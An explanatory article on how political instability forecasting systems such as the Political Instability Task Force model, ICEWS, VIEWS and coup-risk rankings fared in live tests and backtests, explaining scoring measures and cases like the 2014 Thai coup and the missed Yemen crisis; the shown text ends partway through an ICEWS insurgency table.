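# How political instability forecasting systems have performed in live tests

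## What is a live test of an instability forecast, and how is it scored?

Political instability forecasting estimates how likely a political crisis is in a particular place and period, or how many people it will kill. The crises are mostly state failure (the collapse of a government's authority over its country), coups, mass protests, mass killings of civilians, and war. Work on early warning picked up in the 1970s, and the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia gave it new impetus in the 1990s, according to *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022). Since then, governments and universities have built systems that use data on past violence, economies, institutions and news to issue forecasts on a regular schedule.

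### What the systems forecast, and for whom

Forecasting systems differ in what they try to predict. *ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) describes several of the better-known ones. The US government's State Failure Task Force, later the Political Instability Task Force, tried to forecast political crises two years ahead. The Pentagon's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) covered a range of domestic and international crises. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs an early-warning system for mass atrocities, and the organisation One Earth Future published monthly coup forecasts called CoupCast. EMBERS forecast protests in Latin America.

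VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflicts that involve a state. Its project page, PRIO's *VIEWS*, describes monthly forecasts from 1 to 36 months ahead, for countries and for 55 km squares of land in Africa and the Middle East. Most of the eleven systems that Sweijs and Teer surveyed are less detailed and forecast for whole countries, because economic and political data are available at that level. Their time horizons range from a few days to four years, with the European Union's system looking furthest ahead.

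The main users of these forecasts are foreign and defence ministries, UN agencies and aid organisations. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to one of the project's funders, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users. It also reports more than 5,500 downloads in 2025 from the data platform of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. Forecasters rarely learn how their forecasts are used, because the subject is politically sensitive. One exception is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is working with PRIO on a scheme that would use conflict forecasts to help decide when to release money ahead of a food crisis. The scheme is not yet running.

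### Three kinds of test

The weakest test is in-sample fit, which measures how well a model reproduces the same past events used to estimate it. A model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce almost any record, so a good fit is little evidence that it can forecast.

A backtest is a harder test than scoring a model on its own training data, because researchers score the model on past events they held out. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, ran a careful backtest. They trained a model on data up to a given month, forecast the next month, then added that month to the training data and repeated the process, from February 2005 to August 2020. Each forecast therefore used only data from before the month being forecast. But they were working with hindsight, and they compared several algorithms on those same years before choosing one. Ward, Metternich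 and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, warn of "second-order overfitting", in which researchers tune a model to its test set as well as to its training set.

In a live test, forecasters fix their forecasts before the events happen, and someone scores them afterwards. This is also called a prospective test or a true-future test. In *Introduction*, Hegre, Nygård and colleagues (2017) use the word "forecasting" only for predictions of outcomes that have not yet happened.

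*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, run by the VIEWS team, that included both a live test and a backtest. In late June 2024, thirteen teams submitted their final forecasts of war deaths. The live test covered each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. In the backtest, the same teams forecast war deaths for the years 2018 to 2023, using data up to the previous October for each year.

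The organisers wanted both because a single year yields few events, and scores swing widely from one year to the next. This is the main drawback of live testing. If a year has four coups, one more hit or miss changes a system's recall by 25 percentage points. The alternative is to wait and score forecasts over several years. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021) compared forecasts from 2011 with the conflicts of 2010 to 2018.

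A live test also needs an agreed record of what happened. For war deaths, this usually comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which can finalise its dataset only after the year ends. It therefore publishes provisional "candidate" events every month under looser rules, so the final count may differ slightly from the one forecasters had to start from.

### Scoring a list of warnings

Suppose a model lists 32 of 160 countries as high-risk before a year begins. During that year, 4 countries have a coup, 3 of them on the list.

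| | Coup | No coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Not on the list | 1 | 127 | 128 |
| Total | 4 | 156 | 160 |

Recall is the share of events that a warning preceded:

recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

Precision is the share of warnings that the event followed:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 3 / (3 + 29) = 9%

On its own, the first number overstates how well the system works, and the second understates it. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens in comparable places and periods, is 4 in 160, or 2.5%. Picking 32 countries at random would therefore give an expected precision of 2.5% and catch fewer than one coup on average. The list's precision is nearly four times that, although 29 of its 32 countries had no coup.

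Accuracy, the share of all cases that the forecast gets right, is nearly useless here. The model is right about 130 countries (the 3 hits and the 127 quiet countries off the list), or 81%. A forecast of no coups anywhere would be right about 156 countries, or 97.5%, but would never warn anyone. Accuracy has this problem whenever events are rare, as nearly all the events in this field are.

The list of 32 comes from cutting off a ranking, and the choice of cutoff matters a great deal. Ward and colleagues took a well-known statistical model that James Fearon and David Laitin had published in 2003 to explain civil wars, not to forecast them. They fitted it to data up to 1999 and applied it to 2000–2009, a period with 40 new civil wars in 1,310 cases. With a cutoff at a probability of 50%, the model flagged 2 of the 40 with no false alarms. At 10% it flagged 15, with 245 false alarms, and at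 5% it flagged 24, with 495. The best cutoff depends on how bad a false alarm is for the user compared with a miss. A ministry that responds to a warning by phoning its embassy can tolerate hundreds of false alarms, unlike one that evacuates its staff.

The right cutoff differs from user to user, so researchers often report a score that covers every cutoff. One such score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of non-events that drew a warning) at every possible cutoff. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case with the event above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

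A model can have a high AUC even when most of the countries it flags are false alarms, because precision depends heavily on the base rate and AUC does not. Suppose four of 160 countries had coups, and the model ranked them 5th, 12th, 25th and 50th. Pairing each of them with each of the 156 quiet countries makes 624 pairs, and the coup country ranks higher in 542 of them, so the AUC is 0.87. But the top 32 places contain 3 coup countries and 29 false alarms, a precision of 9%. The false positive rate is only 19%, but 19% of 156 quiet countries is many more than the four countries with coups. If 40 of the 160 countries had coups, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be 57%.

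Published models show the same gap between AUC and precision. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) forecasts the location of violence over 36 months from past patterns alone, with an AUC of 0.93 and an average precision of 0.27. Average precision is the mean of the precision at every cutoff, weighted by how much recall each cutoff adds.

### Scoring probabilities and death counts

Many systems attach a probability to each country. The usual score is then the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

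Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected result by stating the probability they really believe. When events are rare, however, even uninformative forecasts score close to zero. In the coup example, forecasting no coups scores 0.0250, and giving all 160 countries the base rate of 2.5% scores 0.0244. Giving the 32 listed countries 9.4% each and the others 0.8% scores 0.0232, which is only about 5% better than the base rate even though those probabilities were set in hindsight to match the actual frequencies. Fearon and Laitin's model had a Brier score of 0.03 in the test by Ward and colleagues, about the same as a forecast of permanent peace everywhere would have scored.

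Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system gives a 10% chance to each of 200 cases, the event should happen in roughly 20 of them. A forecast that people plan around must be calibrated, but calibration isn't enough. In the coup example, a forecast of 2.5% for every country is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which countries are at higher risk. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues therefore also look for "sharpness", meaning that forecasts concentrate their probability on a narrow range of outcomes while staying calibrated.

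Death counts need a different treatment. In the UCDP record, 87% of country-months have no deaths in state-based conflict, and a few have thousands. A single best guess conveys very little about such a quantity. A 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 averages out at 1.2 deaths, which sounds harmless and hides the only part of the forecast that a crisis planner would care about. So some systems now forecast a whole distribution, and their makers score it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

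CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the count will be x or lower, y is the count that occurred, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is the squared difference between F(x) and 1{x ≥ y}, summed over all values of x. When the forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues compare two forecasts in a small example, using the CRPS, where lower is better. The first forecast puts 90% on zero deaths and 10% on 101. If nobody dies, it scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. If 101 people die, it scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. The second forecast puts half its probability on zero and half on 120, and scores 30 either way. Over one quiet month and one month with 101 deaths, the second forecast does better, with an average of 30 against 41.41. But if 87% of months were quiet, the first would do better, with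 an average of about 11.5. Tables of CRPS values therefore have to be read with the knowledge that cautious forecasts of peace do well on average when most months are quiet. Since the score is in units of deaths, a few very deadly wars can also dominate the average.

When a forecast covers small areas, putting a battle one square away from where it happened loses points twice, once for the square it named and once for the square it missed. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) addresses this by also scoring total deaths across a wider zone and the whole forecast period, on the reasoning that users mostly want to know whether people will die in the area at all.

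### Baselines, onset and continuation

All of these scores need a point of comparison, usually a baseline, which is a simple forecast that a system must beat to show that its complexity helps. The 2019 version of VIEWS used a form of the base rate, the share of months between 1990 and 2014 in which each country had conflict. Another baseline is the no-change model, which forecasts that the present level of violence will continue. The 2023/24 competition used a forecast of zero deaths everywhere and a version of the no-change model that spread some uncertainty around the last observed count. The organisers later added a benchmark called conflictology, which uses the counts of the past 12 months as the forecast distribution.

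The no-change model is a stronger baseline than it sounds because violence tends to persist. A country at war this month will very probably be at war next month. Forecasting that violence will continue is therefore much easier than forecasting its onset, the start of violence in a place that was peaceful. The no-change model has a recall of zero on onsets because it forecasts peace for every peaceful country.

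Even conflict onsets can be easy to forecast, because most are relapses. Mueller and Rauh define an onset as any month with a conflict death that follows a month without one, and by that definition almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the previous conflict. The chance that violence starts again is close to 40% just after it stops, but after ten peaceful years the monthly chance is around 0.2%. They call forecasting onsets after ten peaceful years the "hard problem". They tested a model that used only the time since past violence, and its AUC was 0.92 across all cases but 0.53, about the same as guessing, among countries with ten years of peace. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that different systems largely agree on which countries are most at risk. Some of that agreement may only reflect the systems' shared information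 about where recent wars took place.

Ward and colleagues had the same problem with their newer model, which forecast whether a country would be in conflict in a given month. Its AUC was 0.98 on months held out of its training data, but most of the conflicts in those months were already under way and only four were new. The model's forecast probability of conflict was 26% for Senegal and 11% for Nigeria in the months when fighting began there, but about 0.04% for Libya in March 2011 and Syria in October 2011.

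## How accurate were live forecasts of state failure, coups and mass killings?

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whose work the CIA funds, tried to forecast which stable countries would fall into crisis about two years later, the harder part of the forecasting problem. Its members built a small statistical model and tested it on past data. Several people who had worked for the Task Force then began publishing ranked lists of countries, which anyone could check against the news.

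### The Task Force's global model

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, counted four kinds of event as instability: revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides (including "politicides", the mass killing of political opponents) and "adverse regime changes". Adverse regime changes are usually sharp turns from democracy towards authoritarian rule, but they also include the collapse of a central government, as in Somalia in the early 1990s. The team treated events that overlapped, or followed each other within five years, as one episode. By this definition, 141 episodes began between 1955 and 2003, about three a year, and an episode began in fewer than 2% of country-years.

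Because onsets of instability are rare, the researchers used the case-control method from medicine, which might compare heart-attack patients with similar people who stayed healthy. They matched each of 117 onsets with three randomly chosen stable countries from the same region and year, then compared conditions in all these countries two years earlier. They tested many economic, social and political variables and kept four.

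| Condition two years earlier | Compared with | Odds of an onset multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Armed conflict in four or more bordering states | Fewer than four | 22.0 |
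| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | The 25th percentile | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination against a minority | None | 1.9 |

Regime type accounts for most of the model's predictive power. "Factionalism" means politics dominated by polarised blocs that refuse to compromise, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. Ethnic diversity, inequality and oil exports, which are prominent in theories of civil war, added nothing once these four variables were in the model. Neural networks were not substantially more accurate. When the team measured the variables four years before the onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to about 75%. The longer lead time is useful to planners, but the small drop in accuracy also suggests that the model responds to very little that changes quickly.

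With a cutoff set to make the error rates for onsets and stable cases roughly equal, the model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the stable cases. Accuracy figures like these reached policymakers. A report from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress funds, credited certain models with "a demonstrated accuracy of over 80 percent". Such figures are easy to misread because onsets made up a quarter of the cases in the matched sample, compared with about one in fifty in the real world.

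Goldstone and colleagues also ran a test with a realistic proportion of crises. They imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994 and used it every year to rank all the countries not already in crisis, with data from two years before. From 1995 to 2004 she would have made 1,246 forecasts, and 21 crises began. Eighteen of the 21 (86%) were in countries the model had ranked in the top fifth. The top fifth also included 233 false alarms, so precision was 7%, about four times the base rate of 1.7%. In a typical year, about two of the 25 countries on the analyst's list would have had a crisis.

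The contrast is larger in the highest-risk tenth of each ranking. In the matched samples, an onset followed 87% of these cases. In the worldwide test, there were 14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years, or about 11%.

The worldwide test was a backtest that slightly favored the model. No analyst could have had this model in 1994, because the Task Force chose its four variables using data that ran to 2003 and already contained 17 of the 21 onsets. The other four onsets came from a 2006 update, after the team had settled on the model. The model had put three of those four countries in the top fifth and missed the war in southern Thailand that began in 2004. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only four events.

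An outside team, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), later tested the model on more recent years in *The Future is a Moving Target*. They found that its predictive power had varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. This is the closest thing to a live test of the global model, because its variables were chosen before the later events, although Bowlsby and colleagues did the scoring afterwards.

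Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change from one period to another. Some of the peak in accuracy may also come from overlap between the test decade and the data used to choose the variables. They found similar declines in two other published models, one of armed conflict and one of nonviolent uprisings. Erica Chenoweth, one of Bowlsby's co-authors, had also co-written the uprisings model.

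Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 do not fully explain the model's decline, but the uprisings did expose a weakness. The model could identify partial democracies with bitter factional politics as fragile, but it could not capture the risk that a wave of protest might bring down long-standing dictatorships. The uprisings broke out in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the safest kind of regime. Its forecast for 2011 would have used data from 2009, before the unrest began. Its only variable for trouble spreading across borders counts armed conflicts in neighbouring states, so mass protests next door would not have raised a country's score.

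### Forecasting when a leader will fall

Andreas Beger, a political scientist at Duke University, wrote that existing models are good at distinguishing countries with a low risk of civil war, such as Denmark, from those with a higher risk, such as Mauritania. They are much worse at predicting when a war will start in a country like Mauritania. Wealth and regime type hardly change from month to month, so they cannot explain why a crisis comes in May and not in March. Forecasting the timing requires data that change more quickly.

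In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) used Task Force funding to try to build a model with both kinds of data. They forecast "irregular leadership changes", in which a leader gains or loses power by means that break the country's own rules. The category includes coups, successful rebellions and resignations forced by protest, and it counts the resignation of Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, during protests over austerity in 2012. There were 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. Classic military coups made up 35% of them and mass protests another 38%.

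The forecasts used split-population duration regression, which has two parts. One part estimates the chance that a country is at risk at all, mostly from variables that change slowly, such as wealth. The other estimates how soon an irregular change of leadership will come if the country is at risk, mostly from variables that change quickly, such as the monthly number of protests in ICEWS, the Pentagon's event data. Ordinary duration models leave out the first part and assume that every country would eventually have an irregular change, which is implausible for a country like Denmark.

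The team built seven of these models around different themes, such as protest, conflict inside the government, financial trouble and contagion from neighbouring countries. They combined the models into an ensemble, a weighted average that gives more weight to models that forecast well and differ from the others. The contagion model got 68% of the weight, the internal-conflict model 29%, and the other five about 3% combined.

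Each month's forecasts combine into a six-month probability:

p(six months) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₆)

A country with a 1% risk every month therefore has a risk of just under 6% over half a year.

On held-out data, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.84. The test period contained only eight country-months with an irregular change and 3,764 without one, so one or two more events could have changed the AUC noticeably. At the authors' preferred cutoff, the model caught about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its warnings came within six months of a change.

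### The Thai coup of 2014

On 8 May 2014, the team sent the Task Force its forecasts for April to September. The Thai army took power on 22 May. The same day, *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (Predictive Heuristics, 2014) reported on the group's blog that Thailand had ranked fourth on a list of 168 countries.

This forecast was a success, with some qualifications. The model's data stopped in March, well before the coup, but the report went out one day after Thailand's Constitutional Court had removed the prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra. The report mentions the ruling and says it would count as an irregular leadership change. So by the time the Task Force could read the forecast, the kind of event it covered had arguably already happened in Thailand, although the coup had not.

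It is also unclear which forecast to score. A revised version of the report ranks Thailand fifth, with a probability of 6%. On the day of the coup it was fourth, and a reader of the blog calculated from the table that its probability was 9%. Beger confirmed this figure. The difference doesn't matter here, but a live test needs the list exactly as first issued.

The reader wondered how impressive a 9% forecast was, given that it implied a 91% chance of no change. Beger replied that such events are extremely rare and that 9% was about 50 times the base rate. But 9% is a six-month probability, and the base rate he used, 0.17%, is monthly. Over six months the base rate is about 1%, so the forecast for Thailand was about nine times the average, which is still a strong signal.

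The same reader made a better objection, that anyone who reads *The Economist* could have drawn up a similar list. An even simpler method, using the report's data, would have been to list every country with an irregular leadership change since 2001. That list would have had 31 names, including Thailand and fifteen of the top twenty countries on the 2014 list. The other five in the top twenty were Bosnia and Herzegovina, India, Turkey, Russia and Israel.

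### The list for 2015 and the miss in Yemen

During 2015 the forecasts became monthly. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, report that they issued each six-month forecast between five days and two weeks after its window had opened. They describe the models' accuracy on held-out data as high. That is a backtest result, but the published lists allow a rough check of the live forecasts.

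| Rank | April–September 2014 | January–June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ukraine, 28% | Burkina Faso, 5.8% |
| 2 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, 19% | Egypt, 5.5% |
| 3 | Yemen, 10% | Ukraine, 4.4% |
| 4 | Egypt, 7% | India, 3.8% |
| 5 | Thailand, 6% | Somalia, 3.8% |
| 6 | Guinea, 5% | Afghanistan, 3.5% |
| 7 | India, 4% | Nigeria, 3.0% |

None of the seven countries on the 2015 list had an irregular leadership change between January and June. Burkina Faso's presidential guard seized power for about a week, but not until September. The seven probabilities together implied only about a one-in-four chance that any of these countries would have a change, so this result was likely. But the forecasters also expected a list of this length to catch about half of all irregular changes. At the 2001–2014 rate of 1.7 changes per half-year, that would be about 0.85 changes, nearly three times the 0.3 that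 the seven probabilities add up to. Either the probabilities were too low, the expected recall was too high, or such changes had become much rarer.

The one change missing from the list was in Yemen. Houthi rebels took the capital, Sana'a, in September 2014. President Hadi resigned in January 2015, withdrew his resignation in February and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. The model ranked Yemen 33rd. The forecasters also drew up a longer list, with 25 more countries, which they expected to include three-quarters of all changes, but Yemen missed that list by one place.

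Beger and his colleagues acknowledged in a Predictive Heuristics post-mortem, *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)*, that the forecast was not strictly live. Changes to the data had delayed it, and Hadi's fall seemed already to have happened by the time the team produced the list. But the model used data only up to December 2014, so the delay gave the forecast no advantage.

They were puzzled because the previous year's model had put Yemen third. After some experimenting they found that Yemen ranked high only under three conditions together:

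- The model used data from 2001 onwards and left out the 1990s.
- The team used the 2014 versions of the seven models.
- The data included some suspicious values for the share of Yemen's population excluded from political power.

If any of these changed, Yemen's ranking fell.

The 1990s data caused trouble because ICEWS takes its events from news reports, and far fewer reports were available for those years. If the database shows few events for a month in 1993, that may only be because it had few stories for that month. The team tried to correct for this by adding the total number of events each month to every model, but suspected this was not enough. They also had to drop some variables that were unavailable for the 1990s.

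A simpler explanation for the suspicious values is that the source for ethnic exclusion stopped in 2010 and a statistical procedure had filled in the later years. It put Yemen's excluded population at about 20%, when the last recorded figure was zero. The filled-in values also varied within a single year, which was an error because the source records only one value a year. For 2015 the team instead carried the last recorded value forward, which was more defensible and lowered Yemen's rank.

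So Yemen's high ranking in 2014 came partly from a data error, though it would look like foresight. According to the paper, the corrected value of zero might also be wrong, since whether Yemen had ethnic divisions in access to power was open to debate. In that case, the error may have accidentally brought the model closer to the truth. It would be very hard to learn this from the hit rate alone.

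The model responded to events for a while. In August 2014 the Houthis staged mass protests in Sana'a after the government cut fuel subsidies, and Yemen rose to ninth in the September forecast. Its rank then fell, and stayed the same from December onwards because live forecasts had to carry forward the last available values for nearly every variable. A backtest that uses the actual data for each month does not have this problem.

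The team argues that rank 33 out of about 155 was still in the top fifth, and that the models would probably have reacted to the January crisis if rerun with January data. Both points are fair, but a warning that arrives with the crisis is of limited use. The simple list of countries with an irregular change since 2001 would have included Yemen, whose president had stepped down under pressure in 2012. It also included Thailand, and was about as long as the team's own extended list. Two events are far too few to show that the simple list was the better method, but the programme could easily have published this comparison with every forecast.

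### Yearly rankings of coup risk

Jay Ulfelder, a co-author of the global model and at that time the Task Force's research director, published a coup forecast every year from 2012 to 2015. He also wrote a paper on a tournament comparing statistical techniques for forecasting political change up to two years ahead, and summarized it on the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2012). The techniques gave similar results when they used the same theory and data. Most were good at separating high-risk from low-risk countries, but none was very precise.

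His coup forecasts were similar. *Predicting the coups of 2014* (*Christian Science Monitor*, 2014) describes how he sorted countries into fifths by risk and quotes his warning that the safest bet for almost any country in almost any year is that no coup attempt will occur. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *Calculating The Coup Odds* (2014), he estimated from historical data that nearly 80% of the countries with coup attempts in 2014 would be in his top fifth. If there were four such countries, three would probably be in that fifth. As in the worked example earlier, that would mean 29 false alarms and a precision of 9%.

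Coups took place in two of his top ten countries for 2012, Mali and Guinea-Bissau, and the blog post *Madagascar in the Top 5!... in 2013 Coup Risk Estimates* (2013) credits these hits with giving the model some notoriety. In 2014 Thailand was tenth on his list when its army seized power. But these three hits are the cases that journalists and bloggers chose to write about. Calculating recall properly would require counting every coup attempt in all four years, including the failed ones that got less attention.

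Ulfelder stopped after 2015, and two of the Duke forecasters took over. Ward and Beger (2017) ranked 161 countries in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, with Burundi first at 12%. They gave Turkey a 10% chance, 4% for a successful coup and 6% for a failed one. The United States ranked 103rd at about 2%, higher than nearly all other developed democracies, mainly because its infant mortality is high for a rich country. They acknowledged that their models could not account for what was new about the incoming Trump administration.

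*Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (Predictive Heuristics, 2017) describes two kinds of model trained on coups from 1960 to 2006: lasso regression, which discards variables that contribute little, and random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. The models were tested on data from 2007 to 2016, and the AUC for coup attempts of any kind was 0.81.

The equivalent score for the trade-off between precision and recall was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the countries the models flagged had no coup. A model's AUC can rise while its precision–recall score falls, so the AUC alone can be misleading. For failed coups, the lasso model's AUC rose from 0.77 in training to 0.84 in the test, but its precision–recall score fell from 0.09 to 0.05.

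Part of the reason is that coups had become rarer, which lowers precision. There had been two to four attempts a year over the previous fifteen years, compared with five to ten for much of the period covered by the models' training data. Ward and Beger's forecasts implied about five attempts in 2017, which they thought was probably too high. A later test set from the same forecasters contains 18 country-years with a coup attempt between 2010 and 2019, fewer than two a year.

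A second problem is missing data. The forecast covered 161 of the 195 states that existed in 2016. About 30% of coup attempts since 1960 were also missing from the training data, mostly because the World Bank had no economic figures for the country in that year. Many of the gaps were newly independent states in the 1960s and 1970s, where one would expect coups. The forecasters acknowledged that this was suboptimal.

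They also checked whether the model would have predicted the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016. Using only data from before that year, it ranked Turkey 26th for any coup attempt and 11th for a failed one. In 2015 it had not rated Turkey as high risk. This is a good result, but the test was retrospective, and the researchers knew about the coup attempt when they built the model. Ulfelder's forecast, which was available in 2015, did not rank Turkey near the top.

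Ward and Beger promised to check their 2017 forecasts when the year was over. The accuracy figures they published with their 2020 forecasts, in Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*, come instead from another backtest, in which they re-ran the models for each year from 2010 to 2019 and scored the results. It covers the 18 country-years mentioned above. The AUC was again 0.81, and the precision–recall score was 0.047, about four times what random guessing would give. That is roughly the same advantage over the base rate as the Task Force's global model had in its top fifth, even though the coup forecasters had newer methods and many more variables.

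The long decline in coups then stopped. The military has overthrown a run of African governments since 2020, and forecasters start from a list of these coups when they answer the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa in the next six months?* The 2017 forecasters had wondered whether mobile phones and the internet were making coups harder to carry out, and they included both as variables in their models. Phones and internet access have not become scarcer since 2020, so any model that treated the decline as a lasting effect of technology would have predicted too few coups in the following years.

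CoupCast, One Earth Future's system, used data on coups as far back as 1920 to estimate each national leader's chance of falling to a coup in each month. Monthly forecasts are more useful to an embassy than yearly ones, but they are harder to score. If such a system listed the 20 leaders most at risk every month, it would issue 240 warnings a year. If there were four coup attempts that year and the system warned of them all, its precision would still be less than 2%.

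### Mass killing

Genocide is the rarest of these events. In the Task Force's data, all but one of the genocides and politicides took place during a larger crisis that had begun with a civil war or a regime change. The exception was the Syrian government's killings in 1981 and 1982. Unlike in coup forecasting, then, the countries most at risk are largely those already in trouble, and the global model leaves these out because it only covers stable countries. A useful forecast of mass killing has to identify which existing crises will get much worse.

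The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project publishes a ranking of countries by their risk of a new mass killing, which it defines as an armed group's deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. Based on tests on past data, the museum estimates that about two out of three countries that go on to have a new mass killing are in its top 30. If two new mass killings began in a year, a list of 30 that caught two-thirds of them would contain about 29 false alarms on average. Unlike Ulfelder's series, the museum's ranking has continued, so a government could now check its accuracy by comparing the old lists with what happened.

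The Atrocity Forecasting Project at the Australian National University first models the risk of instability, then the risk that instability will lead to genocide or politicide. In a backtest published in 2013 and covering 1988 to 2003, its model caught 10 of 11 onsets and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the country-years without one. With around 160 countries over 16 years, that is roughly 500 false alarms. The top of the ranking was more useful, as 6 of the 11 onsets came in the 5% of countries with the highest estimated risk each year, or about eight countries.

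The project's public forecasts are lists for periods of about five years, starting with 2011 to 2015. A longer window makes a list look more precise, because more can happen in five years than in one, but it is less useful to a government deciding when to act. It also does little to solve the shortage of events, since only three or four onsets would occur in five years at the 1988–2003 rate.

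## What did the Pentagon's event-data system, ICEWS, achieve in use?

The Duke group's leadership forecasts took their monthly protest counts from ICEWS, a much larger project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started ICEWS in 2007 to warn the US military's regional commands of coming crises. In a 2013 talk at the State Department, *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, the political scientist Philip Schrodt, who worked on the project, called it the largest quantitative study of conflict since the 1970s.

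### From news stories to forecasts

ICEWS begins with event data. In its first phase, the software extracted 3 million events from 8 million news stories, using only the first four sentences of each. It identifies events by matching words against long dictionaries of actors and verb phrases. In the sentence "Police fired on protesters in Manila", for example, it would match the police, the protesters and a phrase for armed attack, then record who did what to whom, when and where. Each type of event also has a score for how hostile or cooperative it is.

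Automated coding is fast and cheap but makes mistakes. Ward, Metternich and colleagues reported in an April 2012 draft of *Stepping into the Future* that newer software had raised the share of correctly coded events from 50% to over 70%. Human coders reach about 80% at best.

The next step is to forecast five kinds of crisis for each country and month:

- **Rebellion:** organised opposition that seeks autonomy or independence.
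- **Insurgency:** organised opposition that aims to overthrow the central government.
- **Ethnic or religious violence:** violence between groups that is not aimed mainly at the government.
- **Domestic political crisis:** serious opposition that stops short of rebellion or insurgency, such as disruptive strikes.
- **International crisis:** conflict, or tension that could lead to conflict, between states.

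At first the system covered 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area, from India to Fiji. Several teams built models that combined event data with slower-moving facts about each country. The Duke team's rebellion model, for example, counted hostile statements between the government and the opposition three months earlier. These statements raised the forecast risk most in countries where one or two ethnic groups were shut out of power, and hardly at all where none were.

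Finally, ICEWS combines the models. Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, in *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging*, showed how this could work with three insurgency models. They trained the models on data from 1999 to 2007, used 2008 and 2009 to decide how much weight to give each, and tested the combined forecast on 2010. One model got 85% of the weight, another got 14%, and the third, a crude model that used little besides population and economic growth, got almost none.

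The combined forecast of insurgency was wrong in 20 of the 348 country-months of 2010. The best single model was wrong in 28, and a forecast of no insurgency anywhere would have been wrong in 35. Combining models improved accuracy, but this was a backtest, and a no-change model would have been much harder to beat.

### The accuracy figures of 2010

Sean O'Brien, who ran ICEWS at DARPA, published its early results in a 2010 article. In the first phase, several groups competed to forecast past crises. DARPA's targets for the quarters of 2005 and 2006 were 80% accuracy, 75% precision and 80% recall. According to a DARPA chart that Schrodt reproduced, the winning team, led by the defence company Lockheed Martin, beat the targets for rebellion, insurgency and ethnic or religious violence. The chart does not show the team beating them for domestic political or international crises.

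These were all backtests rather than live forecasts, because the programme began in 2007, after the crises of 2005 and 2006 were over. DARPA also used the results to pick a winner, and the best of several entrants on one test will usually do a little worse on the next.

O'Brien's article also reports that the modellers placed only four of 16 rebellions, political upheavals and outbreaks of ethnic violence in the right quarter, and nine in the right year. Those recall rates of 25% and 56% were well below the target of 80%. The most likely explanation is that the target covered every quarter with a crisis, including the many in which an earlier crisis continued, while the 16 cases tested whether the models could predict when an event would happen.

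The accuracy figures are even less informative, because crises are rare. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy built a similar model for 25 countries, with crises in about 6% of the half-month periods they studied. Its accuracy was usually above 90%, but they judged its precision and recall too low and too erratic.

Schrodt ran into a similar problem when he tried to forecast ICEWS crises with a rival dataset, GDELT. GDELT is a free collection of 200 million events since 1979, which software codes from news reports around the world. Accuracy was between 91% and 98% in all four of his tests, but recall was only 64% to 67% in three of them. GDELT has far more events than ICEWS, but its size overstates the information in it because many newspapers report the same event.

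### Three months of new data

Ward and colleagues fitted the insurgency model to data up to the end of 2010. To guard against second-order overfitting, they then applied it to January–March 2011, using data they received only after they had finished building the model.

| Country | Average forecast probability | Insurgency recorded? | Insurgent events per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 99.6% | Yes | 3.67 |
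| India | 48.7% | Yes | 3.67 |
| Bangladesh | 48.1% | No | 1.33 |
| Laos | 47.3% | No | 1.00 |
| Indonesia | 34.7% | No | 2.67 |
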